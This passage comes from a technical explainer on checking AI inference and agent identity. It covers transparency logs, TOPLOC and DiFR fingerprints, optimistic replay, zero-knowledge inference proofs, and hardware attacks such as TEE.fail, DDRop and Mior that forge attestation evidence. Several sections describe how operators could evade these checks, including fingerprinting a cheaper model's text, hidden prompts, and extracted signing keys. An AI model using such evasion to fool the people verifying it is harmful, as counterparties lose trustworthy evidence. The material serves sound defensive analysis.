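| What outsiders can examine | Images of production builds, some source code | Logged hashes and a detailed design paper; builds not fully reproducible | Digests and a technical brief |
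| Published outside reviews | EY, on how nodes get certificates | Trail of Bits and NCC Group | NCC Group |

Apple gives outsiders the most software to examine, and Meta has published the most thorough account of its own mistakes. Nobody has published an equally detailed audit of PCC's software, so Meta's long list of flaws isn't evidence that its system was worse than the other two.

### What users still have to trust

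The vendor also writes the software that performs the phone's check. Apple writes the program that looks up nodes in the log, and Meta writes WhatsApp. If either sent one person an update that skipped the check, the server log would contain no sign of it. A log of client software can help. Google's log for Pixel phones, for example, lets owners check that their phone's system image is one that Google published. But this works only if whoever performs that check can be trusted.

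Publishing a software image lets people inspect it, but few do. Reading compiled code is slow, and a backdoor can be very small.

A deeper objection is that Apple both makes the chips and runs the servers. Mike Hearn points out, in a comment quoted in the 2024 collection of reactions, that every attestation depends on somebody's assertion that a certain key is inside a genuine chip. Normally the chip's maker doesn't run the servers, so it has little to gain from a false assertion. Apple, however, could certify a key it had generated outside any chip, and a machine with that key could report the measurements of a logged build while running something else. *OpenPcc* also calls Apple's guarantees questionable because the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party.

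Apple requires three teams and an outside observer when it issues certificates, so a secret order to forge one would involve many people. Hearn accepts that these safeguards would help in many scenarios, but doubts that employees or an auditor would defy Apple if it really wanted to cheat. The move to Google Cloud addresses his doubt better, at least for the machines there, because Apple can't certify a fake Intel processor or NVIDIA GPU, and Google can't get a phone to accept software that Apple hasn't approved.

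The log is a stronger defence against a vendor that changes its server software. If a government orders Apple to add a backdoor to PCC, Apple has to log the modified build before any phone will use it. The entry stays in the log, and Apple is due to publish the software image within 90 days. If it doesn't, researchers can ask why. A backdoor for one person is harder still, because the phone hides its owner's identity from the load balancer. Apple would have to modify the software for everybody, which gives more people a chance to discover the backdoor.

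All three companies send the evidence to the user's own device, so a manufacturer that receives a message from someone else's agent, such as the valve seller's, gets no proof of what produced it. But the seller could copy the design by logging the hash of every scaffold build and system prompt, with an outside witness. The manufacturer's agent would then refuse to negotiate with anything unlogged. Even if the seller changed its prompt every hour, the log would take more than a century to reach a million entries, and each proof would still need at most 20 hashes. The manufacturer couldn't read a secret prompt from its hash, but if a new entry appeared ten minutes before its negotiation, it could ask the seller what had changed.

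## Checking inference on computers run by strangers

Apple photographs, seals and certifies its servers before any phone will use them. Some networks sell computing power from machines that nobody has inspected, because anyone with a suitable GPU can join and earn money by running models. Many of these GPUs are consumer cards that can't produce attestation evidence. Even when a GPU can produce it, the owner has physical access to the machine and may be able to tamper with it. Customers therefore have to check the results instead of the machines.

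Suppose the valve seller moves its open-weight model to one of these networks because the price is low. An operator it doesn't know now answers each prompt, and could save money by running a smaller or compressed model. The seller has the weights, so it can run some of the same prompts on its own GPU and compare the results. The network can also require operators to send data from inside the model, which text-only tests don't use. But if the seller required an exact match, it would accuse honest operators of cheating.

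### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which is like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The processor rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 both times. But 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1008, which rounds up to 1010.

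The order of the additions depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, the kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation), and the batch size. A server that handles twenty requests together may split its sums differently from one that handles two, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, other customers' requests can also affect which weights process a token.

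These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ran 1,000 times on the same input and produced 80 different answers, even though it always took the most probable token. Special kernels can remove this variation when the hardware and software are identical, but a network of strangers' computers has many kinds of hardware.

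### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the largest activations

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models on distributed hardware, developed a check that tolerates rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the check, which uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Rounding mostly distorts small activations, because when two nearly equal numbers cancel, the small result is largely rounding error. In 2,000 test queries, the exponents (which give a number's rough size) matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

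The check has four steps:

1. **Record.** While the operator's machine writes the answer, its software saves the 128 largest activations of the last layer, with their positions, once every 32 tokens. It does the same once for the prompt.
2. **Encode.** The software compresses each set into 258 bytes and sends it with the answer.
3. **Recompute.** A checker with the same weights runs the model over the prompt and the finished answer in one parallel pass.
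4. **Compare.** The checker accepts the answer if the activations agree within a tolerance.

The encoding works because a few points determine a curve. Suppose the software keeps only two activations, 5 at position 3 and 13 at position 7. Exactly one straight line passes through those points, y = 2x - 1, so the operator can send 2 and -1 instead of two positions and two values. If the checker finds 5 and 12 at the same positions, rounding may explain the difference between 12 and 13. Another model might have its largest activations at positions 2 and 9, where the formula gives 3 and 17, numbers unrelated to that model's values.

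For 128 points, the curve is a polynomial with 128 coefficients of two bytes each. TOPLOC computes it in whole numbers modulo a suitable divisor, so the encoding adds no rounding errors. A 512-token answer needs 17 fingerprints, or about 4.4 KB. Storing all of the last layer's activations instead would take 262 KB for every 32 tokens.

The third step is fast because the checker already has the text. A GPU writing an answer has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token, but it can process a finished text all at once. Ong and colleagues report that validating a result from Llama-2-13B takes 81 milliseconds, and that the operator's extra work takes 0.26 milliseconds per token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) puts the check at up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, while *DiFR* says a parallel pass often processes tokens only three to five times as fast.

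For the comparison, TOPLOC separates each activation into its exponent and its mantissa (the digits). The checker rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, if the remaining mantissas differ by more than 10 units on average, or if their median difference exceeds 8.

| What differed from the claimed run | Differing exponents out of 128 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the attention kernels | At most 28 | Accepted |
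| Short hidden prompt to praise tacos | At least 67 | Rejected |
| Hidden prompt to avoid the topic of poverty | At least 74 | Rejected |
| Hidden prompt to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 | Rejected |
| Another model | At least 125 | Rejected |

Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after seeing the errors in these experiments. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the method works. The honest runs used three models with eight to ten billion parameters, on data-center and consumer GPUs.

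TOPLOC also detected when an operator used 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Operators more commonly cut costs by going from 16 bits to 8, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin for telling those two apart. They think the check may be reliable in that case only if both sides use the same hardware and attention kernel. They also expect small prompt edits and slight further training to be hard to detect, so an answer might still pass if the operator deleted "do not" from the valve seller's prompt.

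#### A genuine fingerprint for someone else's text

An operator can also let a small model write the answer, run the claimed model over the finished text in one parallel pass, and fingerprint that run. The check succeeds because the claimed model did process the text, even though it didn't write it. The operator could save more than half the cost if the small model is cheap enough, since *DiFR* estimates that the parallel pass costs only a fifth to a third as much as writing the answer with the claimed model. This conflicts with the paper's argument that such an operator gains nothing because it has to run the correct model anyway.

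Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Strangers' machines generated the answers, so Prime Intellect's validators checked the sampling and ran sanity checks on the data, in addition to checking the TOPLOC fingerprints.

### DiFR: repeating the random choices

*DiFR* closes this gap by checking how the operator chose each token. A model scores every possible token, and the sampling software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A formula generates the noise from a number called the seed. If the operator and the checker use the same seed, they get the same noise and should almost always pick the same token.

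Suppose the valve seller's agent is about to state how many valves are in stock.

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 41 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The checker expects 40. If the operator returned 41, the gap is 5.3 - 5.1 = 0.2, which rounding might explain, but if it returned 400, the gap is 2.8, which is much harder to explain. This version of the method, called Token-DiFR, averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is larger than honest runs produce. The operator sends only the text, and the open-source model server vLLM already lets customers set the seed.

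In the experiments, an honest operator's tokens matched the checker's more than 98% of the time. But even a misconfigured model's tokens often matched at a rate above 95%, so one short answer rarely reveals the problem. A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens because it compares activations, as TOPLOC does. It uses a random projection to compress thousands of activations into a few numbers while roughly preserving the distances between them.

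The researchers tested both versions on about a million tokens per configuration from each of three models. They required a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. These are the approximate numbers of tokens needed for near-perfect detection:

| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 100–500 | 1–4 |
| Stored attention data compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | 4–20 |
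| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | Not covered |

Activation-DiFR sends 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check what generated the text.

Token-DiFR did worse when the checker had to allow for different GPUs. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare large gaps largely solved this. One widely used server program differed from the others about as much as 8-bit compression of the attention data did, and the main baseline excludes it. A network that admitted this program would have to accept similar deviations from everyone or keep a separate baseline for each program.

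### How often to check

A customer doesn't have to check every answer if operators lose enough money when they are caught. Suppose cheating on a job saves the operator g, a failed check costs it a penalty S, and the customer checks a random share p of jobs. Cheating brings in g with probability 1 - p and costs S with probability p. Honesty therefore pays better when

p × S > (1 - p) × g, or p > g / (g + S)

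If cheating saves $0.002 per job and the penalty is $1, cheating breaks even when the customer checks 0.002 / 1.002, or about 0.2%, of jobs. At that rate, an operator that cheats on 1,000 jobs saves about $2 on the unchecked ones and pays about $2 in penalties for the two that are checked. Even if a check costs as much as the job, checking adds only about 0.2% to the customer's bill. *INTELLECT-2* describes the same incentive, with rewards for valid batches, penalties for invalid ones, and random checks that operators can't predict.

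The formula assumes that checking a dishonest job always exposes it. If the test catches only half of the dishonest jobs it checks, the customer has to check twice as often. With Token-DiFR, the customer may also have to combine many answers from the same operator before it can penalise that operator.

Penalties also have to be enforceable. An operator that gets caught can abandon its account and return under another name, so the network should collect a deposit before it assigns work and hold it until the time for checking has passed. The operator must send its answer and any fingerprint before it learns which jobs the customer will check, because otherwise it could do only those jobs properly.

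False alarms harm honest operators when failing a check carries a penalty. Ong and colleagues warn that customers might search for prompts that amplify rounding errors enough to make an honest operator fail. Customers would have a reason to do this if they received part of the penalty.

The checkers have to be honest as well. If penalties deter nearly all cheating, a checker can approve every job without running it and almost always be right. *VeriLLM* (2025) calls this the verifier's dilemma. A network can plant wrong answers and penalise checkers who approve them, but this doesn't stop a checker from taking bribes to approve a particular operator's work.

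Finally, g counts only the operator's saving on computation. Suppose a rival of the valve seller pays the operator $5,000 to change one quote. With a penalty of $1, the customer would have to check 99.98% of jobs to deter this. If the customer checked only 0.2% of jobs, the penalty would have to be about $2.5 million. Spot checks therefore suit a network in which operators might cheat to save on electricity, but they are a poor defence against sabotage of a valuable deal.

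### Settling disputes by replay

Optimistic verification accepts a result unless somebody challenges it within a set period. The challenger reruns the job, and if the results differ, a referee decides who is right. The referee may be a small program on a blockchain that couldn't run the whole model, so the two sides first narrow down where they disagree. They compare hashes of their intermediate results at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the disagreement started in the second half; otherwise, it started in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until only one step remains, and the referee computes that step itself. Narrowing a billion steps down to one takes 30 rounds.

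The procedure fails if honest machines round differently, because it would end at a harmless rounding difference and the referee would declare one honest party wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution from Gensyn, a company building a network for machine learning. Gensyn's RepOps library fixes the order of floating-point operations on all hardware, so every machine would compute (1000 + 4) + 4 in that order, round after each addition, and get 1000. The Verde protocol builds on RepOps to settle disputes when several providers have done the same job and disagree. Arun and colleagues call the overhead practical. *TAO* (2025) instead proposes an optimistic scheme that tolerates floating-point differences.

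If all the providers collude, or nobody reruns the job, a false result stands. A challenge period also adds delay, so the valve seller would have to wait until it ended to send each offer, or send one that might be based on a false answer. Giving every job to two providers avoids some of the waiting but doubles the computation.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets the customer verify an answer without a second run of the model or an honest checker. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. The customer can check the proof without a GPU or the weights. Such proofs are usually called zero-knowledge proofs, which means that they reveal nothing beyond the claim being proved. Allen and colleagues point out that people often use the term for proofs that are short but hide nothing.

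The prover first needs a version of the model that computes only with whole numbers. This also removes the rounding problem, because a sum of whole numbers is the same in any order. The prover then encodes the intermediate values of the run as polynomials that satisfy certain equations only if each step was correct. It commits to these polynomials before the checker picks a random point at which to test the equations. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, so if the checker picks from 97 points, a false equation passes with probability at most 3/97. Real systems choose from far more points, about 2^124 for some tests in Sable, a system described below.

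Until recently, such proofs took far too long for large models. The best-known early system, zkLLM from 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues report that it took 803 seconds to validate a result from a model of that size, but *DiFR* gives 803 seconds as the time to produce the proof. The latter is more plausible, because *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a smaller model and found that proving took 388 seconds and checking took only 2.36.

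Two systems published in November 2026 go much further. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic presents FlashProve, which it built with researchers at several other institutions. Its test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters and appears to be the largest model with published proving times. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for models of about 30 billion parameters and longer texts.

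| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B |
| Time to prove | 388 s for one inference | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | About 225 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |
| Proof size | 183 KB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB per request |
| Time to check | 2.4 s | 19 s | 17–21 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

FlashProve is fast for the model's size partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve proves 111 tokens per second on one H100 in batches of 24, but 17 per second when it handles a single request. At the single-request speed, a full 1,024-token request takes about a minute. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

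Proving still takes far more compute than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own integer version of the model, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. That is 32 times the $0.002 the dishonest operator saved in the earlier example. Spot checks are therefore better for routine jobs, while a proof makes more sense when somebody might pay $5,000 to change the answer.

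The proofs also differ in what they cover. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. It doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. Sable's proof covers every token of the reply, the random choices, and the point where the model stopped. Solberg's system competes with FlashProve, but both are open source, so anyone can check these differences.

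Customers have to accept the integer model, which can be slightly worse than the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Its versions of two Qwen3 models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove ordinary floating-point serving with random sampling and hidden prompts. The reported proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

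FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound. But, as Pogorelec explains, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all agree, so people still have to compare them by hand.

Another kind of proof takes less computation because it checks only a sample of the model's work. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values in a hash tree, then reveals the values along randomly chosen paths through the model. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, checking took about 12 milliseconds, and the proof was 3.4 MB. A single check may miss a small change, so this method suits repeated audits better than verifying a single valuable answer.

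### What the manufacturer would learn about the agent

The valve seller could save a fingerprint or a proof with each answer and pass it to the manufacturer. To check a TOPLOC or DiFR fingerprint, or to rerun a job under Verde, the manufacturer needs the model's weights, which in practice means an open-weight model, and enough GPU memory to run it. A cryptographic proof requires neither, but the manufacturer still has to know which model the commitment stands for. With Sable, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights. For a closed model, the proof shows only that the provider used the weights it had committed to.

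The manufacturer also has to know the model's whole input. TOPLOC and DiFR rerun the model on the claimed prompt, so they can detect an instruction added by a network operator, but only if the person checking has the original prompt. If the seller keeps its prompt secret from the manufacturer, an auditor could do the check instead. Song's design would keep the prompt hidden, but then the manufacturer wouldn't know whether the prompt told the model to invent stock levels.

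As with web proofs, the seller could still generate several answers and send only the one it likes best. Sable can prevent this by deriving the seed from a random number that the client supplies. If the manufacturer supplies that number, the seller can't get a different answer from the same prompt, although it can reword a secret prompt and try again.

All these methods check individual runs of the model, not the scaffold around them. If the scaffold passes the model a count of 400 valves when the database lists 40, the model's wrong answer will still have a valid fingerprint. Rerunning the scaffold could expose the error, but only if the seller had kept a trustworthy record of the database's contents at that moment.

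## TEE.fail and DDRop: what follows when the hardware root of trust is broken

Recomputation and cryptographic proofs check what a model did, but the manufacturer still needs hardware evidence for the valve seller's scaffold. That evidence is trustworthy only if the seller can't reach the key that signs it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted such keys from fully updated servers and made genuine chips sign false measurements, with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

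### Who vouches for the evidence

A buyer who accepts attestation evidence relies on one or more companies to certify keys and to say which firmware is safe.

| Evidence | Who certifies the signing key | Who checks the evidence | Who decides what is up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Intel | The buyer, or a service such as Intel Trust Authority | Intel, which rates each platform's firmware level |
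| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD | The buyer, or a verifier it trusts | The verifier, which sets the oldest version it accepts |
| NVIDIA GPUs | NVIDIA | Usually NVIDIA's online service | NVIDIA |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon | The buyer, or a verifier it trusts | Amazon, which maintains the hypervisor |

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) explains that the Provisioning Certification Enclave certifies Intel's quoting keys. SGX and TDX both depend on this enclave. Anyone who obtains its key can certify their own quoting key and sign any measurement they like.

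AMD's evidence depends on similar assumptions. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, the buyer has to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys safe, and issues authentic certificates. The buyer also has to trust that the firmware of the chip's security processor has no exploitable flaws.

If a key leaks, the chip maker can revoke its certificate, and verifiers that fetch the revocation list will reject the key. But somebody has to report the leak first, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) warns that the vendor may take time to act on the report. This procedure suits an owner who discovers a theft, but a seller who extracts the key from its own server has no reason to tell Intel. AWS's certificates expire after three hours, which limits how long a stolen enclave key stays useful even if nobody notices the theft.

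GPU evidence doesn't remove the dependence on the CPU. The buyer still needs the CPU's evidence to learn which software uses the GPU, and services such as NEAR AI connect the two reports by a shared nonce. If the valve seller can forge Intel quotes, it can forward the buyer's nonce to a genuine H100 in another computer, get back a valid GPU report, and write the same nonce into a forged Intel quote so that the two match. The seller's agent can then run on any hardware, with any model and no price filter.

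### Encryption that repeats itself and accepts old data

A TEE encrypts data on its way to memory, so someone who taps the connection sees only ciphertext. The physical attacks tap it with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can observe or disturb the traffic.

Intel and AMD encrypt this memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognise repetitions. Suppose the seller's scaffold stores its current offer at one address, and the observer sees the ciphertexts 83, 17 and 83. The offer changed and then changed back. An observer who knows that the first offer was $40 also knows the third. A program that signs data can leak its secret key in a similar way, because the key determines the order in which the program fetches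 known values.

The encryption also lacks freshness, meaning the processor can't distinguish the latest data in a block of memory from an older version, since both decrypt correctly. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) compares this to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers. If someone stops the owner from adding a line, the notebook still looks genuine.

Intel accepted these weaknesses to protect more memory. Its earlier SGX design for personal computers varied the encryption on every write but, according to *TEE.fail*, supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, compared with 1 TB for the server design. Sakurai adds that Intel has discontinued the earlier design, partly because of its performance.

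Protecting freshness takes more storage and more work per write as memory grows. Suppose the processor keeps a counter for every 64-byte block and protects the counters with a hash tree in which each node covers eight below it. Each write then changes a path through the tree. For 512 MB of memory, there are about 8 million blocks and the tree has eight levels. For 1 TB, there are about 17 billion blocks and twelve levels, and eight-byte counters alone would take up 128 GB.

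### From WireTap to TEE.fail

Two attacks published in 2025 exploited these weaknesses in servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. WireTap passively recorded ciphertexts and matched them to known data. Battering RAM made several addresses refer to the same place in memory, which let an attacker read or replace protected data. Intel (2025) acknowledges that attackers could use both methods against SGX's attestation keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM also broke AMD's SEV-SNP.

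In October 2025, TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, so a seller's use of a newer server does not rule out the attack. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues, who also worked on WireTap, built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. An attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

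TEE.fail extracted the Provisioning Certification Enclave's key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. Anyone holding that key could sign SGX and TDX quotes for software that ran with no protection. A verifier that performed every check described so far, including those on the certificate chain, the nonce and the expected measurements, would have accepted the quotes.

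The researchers then tested their attacks on real applications. Against dstack, the software under NEAR AI Cloud and Phala, they ran a language model's front end outside any TEE and presented NVIDIA attestation evidence from a different computer as their own. Against Secret Network, a blockchain system, they extracted a node's private key directly from its enclave. This gave them the master key that all the network's validators share, so one compromised machine exposed everyone's confidential data. An agent service that gives all its servers the same key would run the same risk.

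Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server chips. They succeeded even with ciphertext hiding, an AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. An application's key can be as useful to a dishonest seller as the chip's own. Suppose the valve seller starts its approved scaffold on an AMD server and obtains genuine evidence that names the key for signing answers. If the seller can extract that key, it can sign answers from any other program, even though the measurement of the scaffold is still accurate.

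The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The intruders who broke into attested inference providers in November 2026 did not compromise the hardware.

### DDRop

TEE.fail only reads memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down so that old laboratory equipment could keep up. DDRop, published in September 2026, changes what the memory holds and works with the memory running at full speed. Its interposer silently discards selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The parts cost $159 per device when bought for ten devices, excluding development and assembly. De Meulemeester and colleagues have released the designs as open source.

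The attack requires one short visit to the server to install the board. After that, the attacker works entirely through software but must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.

The most important result for a counterparty is that an attacker can get a genuine chip to sign a false measurement without stealing a key. The researchers started their own TDX virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. Intel's software then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

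On a dstack machine, this would also undermine the other registers, because the firmware identified by the launch measurement fills the next three. A seller who can run its own firmware under a false launch measurement could make that firmware record the hashes of an approved kernel, and could then record an approved compose hash. When BitRouter compared all these registers with the reference values, they would match.

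De Meulemeester and colleagues also attacked a victim's virtual machine. They switched on its debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and restored the original state so that the victim saw no change. Each attempt to set the debug flag had a 50% chance of success. The attack worked only in TDX's default mode. An optional mode with cryptographic integrity checks prevents one virtual machine from tampering with another in this way, but doesn't prevent an attacker from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. The option therefore helps protect a cloud customer from other customers on the same hardware, but doesn't help a manufacturer whose counterparty wants to misrepresent its own agent.

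DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD servers too, but the forged evidence came from Intel's TDX.

### Attacks through software

Researchers at ETH Zurich have forged AMD's evidence without an interposer. In their Mior attack, published in November 2026, they corrupted the start-up of SEV-SNP, leaving part of the table that protects memory uninitialized. They then copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, although The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) notes that it also needs an attached device such as a graphics card. Servers that run AI models usually have one.

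| | TEE.fail | DDRop | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access to the memory | Yes | One short visit | No |
| Software the attacker must control | Operating system | Hypervisor and BIOS | Hypervisor and BIOS |
| False evidence demonstrated | Any SGX or TDX quote | TDX quote with a false launch measurement | SEV-SNP report with a false measurement |

The Mior team tested only one processor, a Zen 5, but considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected. Its attempts to read and change a protected machine's memory succeeded all 1,000 times. AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS, so the protection it promises should stop this attack. AMD has prepared a firmware fix and planned to send it in December 2026 to server makers, who then have to pass it on to their customers. Until a server has the fix, its owner can forge attestation evidence without opening the case.

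Side channels are another risk, because a hypervisor can infer secrets from timing, memory access or traces left inside the processor without breaking a protected machine's encryption. TDXdown and TDXRay are attacks of this kind on Intel's TDX. On AMD, *SKYFALL* describes how a privileged attacker can read data left in the processor's cache, and reports recovering a disk encryption key from a test machine whose kernel was modified to pause at the right moment. According to The Hacker News, a hypervisor in a real attack could step through the unmodified program until the key appeared. Side channels mainly threaten the confidentiality of prompts and data, but if they reveal the key that signs an agent's answers, they also weaken the proof of the agent's identity.

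### Whom the vendors' threat model leaves out

Intel and AMD don't regard interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access and no protection against tampering or replay, and that it published this limit in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the DDR5 attack out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations.

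This position is reasonable for a large cloud company's data center. The company controls who enters the building, its business depends on thousands of customers who trust it with their data, and it usually has no stake in whether a valve seller's agent tells the truth. Rezabek and colleagues argue that if such a provider physically attacked one customer, the harm to its reputation would far outweigh any gain. Some risk remains from technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access, as De Meulemeester and colleagues mention.

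Attestation offers much weaker protection if the valve seller owns the server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEEs as separating the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. A seller with its own server both runs the chip and controls the data. It has unlimited time with the machine, and nobody checks who enters its server room. If one false quote about stock levels is worth $5,000 to the seller, a single such quote would pay for the parts of 31 DDRop interposers. The seller would also need a suitable server and some skill, but it can download the designs.

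Cloud customers originally used attestation to check a host they had rented. In a negotiation between agents, the seller is often the one renting the host, and the manufacturer wants protection from the seller. Chuang and colleagues find the same mismatch in blockchain networks that admit any machine with valid evidence, wherever it is, and a marketplace for agents with that rule would have it too.

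Where an agent runs therefore affects how much its evidence is worth. A seller who rents a Nitro Enclave has no physical access to Amazon's memory modules. Amazon is both host and root of trust, so the seller controls neither, though this is a disadvantage for anyone who distrusts Amazon. But if the manufacturer receives a TDX quote from a server in the seller's office, it should treat the quote as little better than the seller's own signed statement. The quote still gives some protection against an intruder who reaches the seller's software over the network.

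### Proving where a machine is

A normal TDX quote doesn't show whose building the processor is in. Several designs add this information, mostly by having an organisation vouch for particular machines.

| Design | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware covered |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Any owner | SGX and TDX |
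| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | A cloud provider, through its TPM certificates | TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA |

TEE Anchor is the simplest to follow. Every processor has a unique ID, which appears in its attestation evidence or in the vendor's certificate. Suppose a hosting company owns three servers whose processors have the IDs 17, 42 and 58, and signs a certificate for each. The valve seller has stolen the key from a server in its own office, whose processor has the ID 73. It can forge a quote with any measurement, but Intel's certificate for the stolen key still contains the ID 73. The manufacturer accepts only the hosting company's machines, so it refuses the quote. It would also refuse a quote altered with DDRop on the seller's server.

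Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds of extra checking time on TDX. The hosting company can also revoke its certificate for a server it has sold or suspects, without waiting for Intel. But the manufacturer has to trust the company to guard its building and keep its list accurate. A certificate the valve seller issued for its own server would prove nothing useful.

DCEA, the design from Rezabek and colleagues, also checks the software beneath the protected virtual machine. On a server that the customer rents whole, it works as follows:

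1. The cloud provider certifies the server's TPM.
2. As the server starts, the TPM records hashes of its firmware, hypervisor and other host software.
3. The server creates a signing key that works only while those records match the approved software.
4. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of that key's public half in its Intel quote.
5. The buyer checks the TPM's quote and Intel's quote, and confirms that their overlapping measurements agree.

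The fourth step prevents a seller from combining a TPM quote from a cloud server with a genuine Intel quote from its office, because the Intel quote would contain the wrong hash. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud. In comparing the designs, Sakurai cites quote delays of about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one.

Rezabek and colleagues prove their design secure against an attacker who can't forge hardware signatures. TEE.fail gives an attacker that ability. With a stolen Intel key, the seller could rent one genuine cloud server, take its TPM's quote, and put the matching hash and measurements in a forged Intel quote. To catch this, the buyer should also check that the processor's ID belongs to the cloud provider. This check doesn't replace the others, because it can't detect a malicious hypervisor on one of the provider's machines.

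When the parties can't agree on a single company to trust, they can use the Proof of Cloud Alliance's registry, which several independent organisations maintain together. Members may have to check a machine's location in person, and a majority must approve each entry. This costs more than a certificate from one host, but the buyer doesn't have to trust that host alone.

Proof of location can also disclose more than the seller wants, because a TPM's certificates often reveal the cloud region and zone. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that the protected machine either check the certificates itself and release only the result, or give the buyer a zero-knowledge proof that the provider is on an approved list.

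### More vendors, new keys and different memory

Apple's requirement of two independent roots of trust at Google helps if an attacker has to break both. In TEE.fail, the attackers forged only Intel's evidence and used NVIDIA's from another computer. A second signature adds little unless something independent of the first vendor ties both chips to the same machine. Using both Intel and AMD processors wouldn't be enough either, because their memory encryption shares the weaknesses that TEE.fail and DDRop exploit.

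Chip makers can replace keys when they fix a flaw. AMD derives its signing keys from a secret root seed by hashing it repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. With the toy hash from earlier (square the number, divide by 97, keep the remainder), a root seed of 13 might give 72 for version 3, 43 for version 2 and 06 for version 1. Someone who steals the version 2 seed can hash it to get version 1's, but can't reverse a real hash function to get version 3's. A verifier that requires version 3 is safe from the thief.

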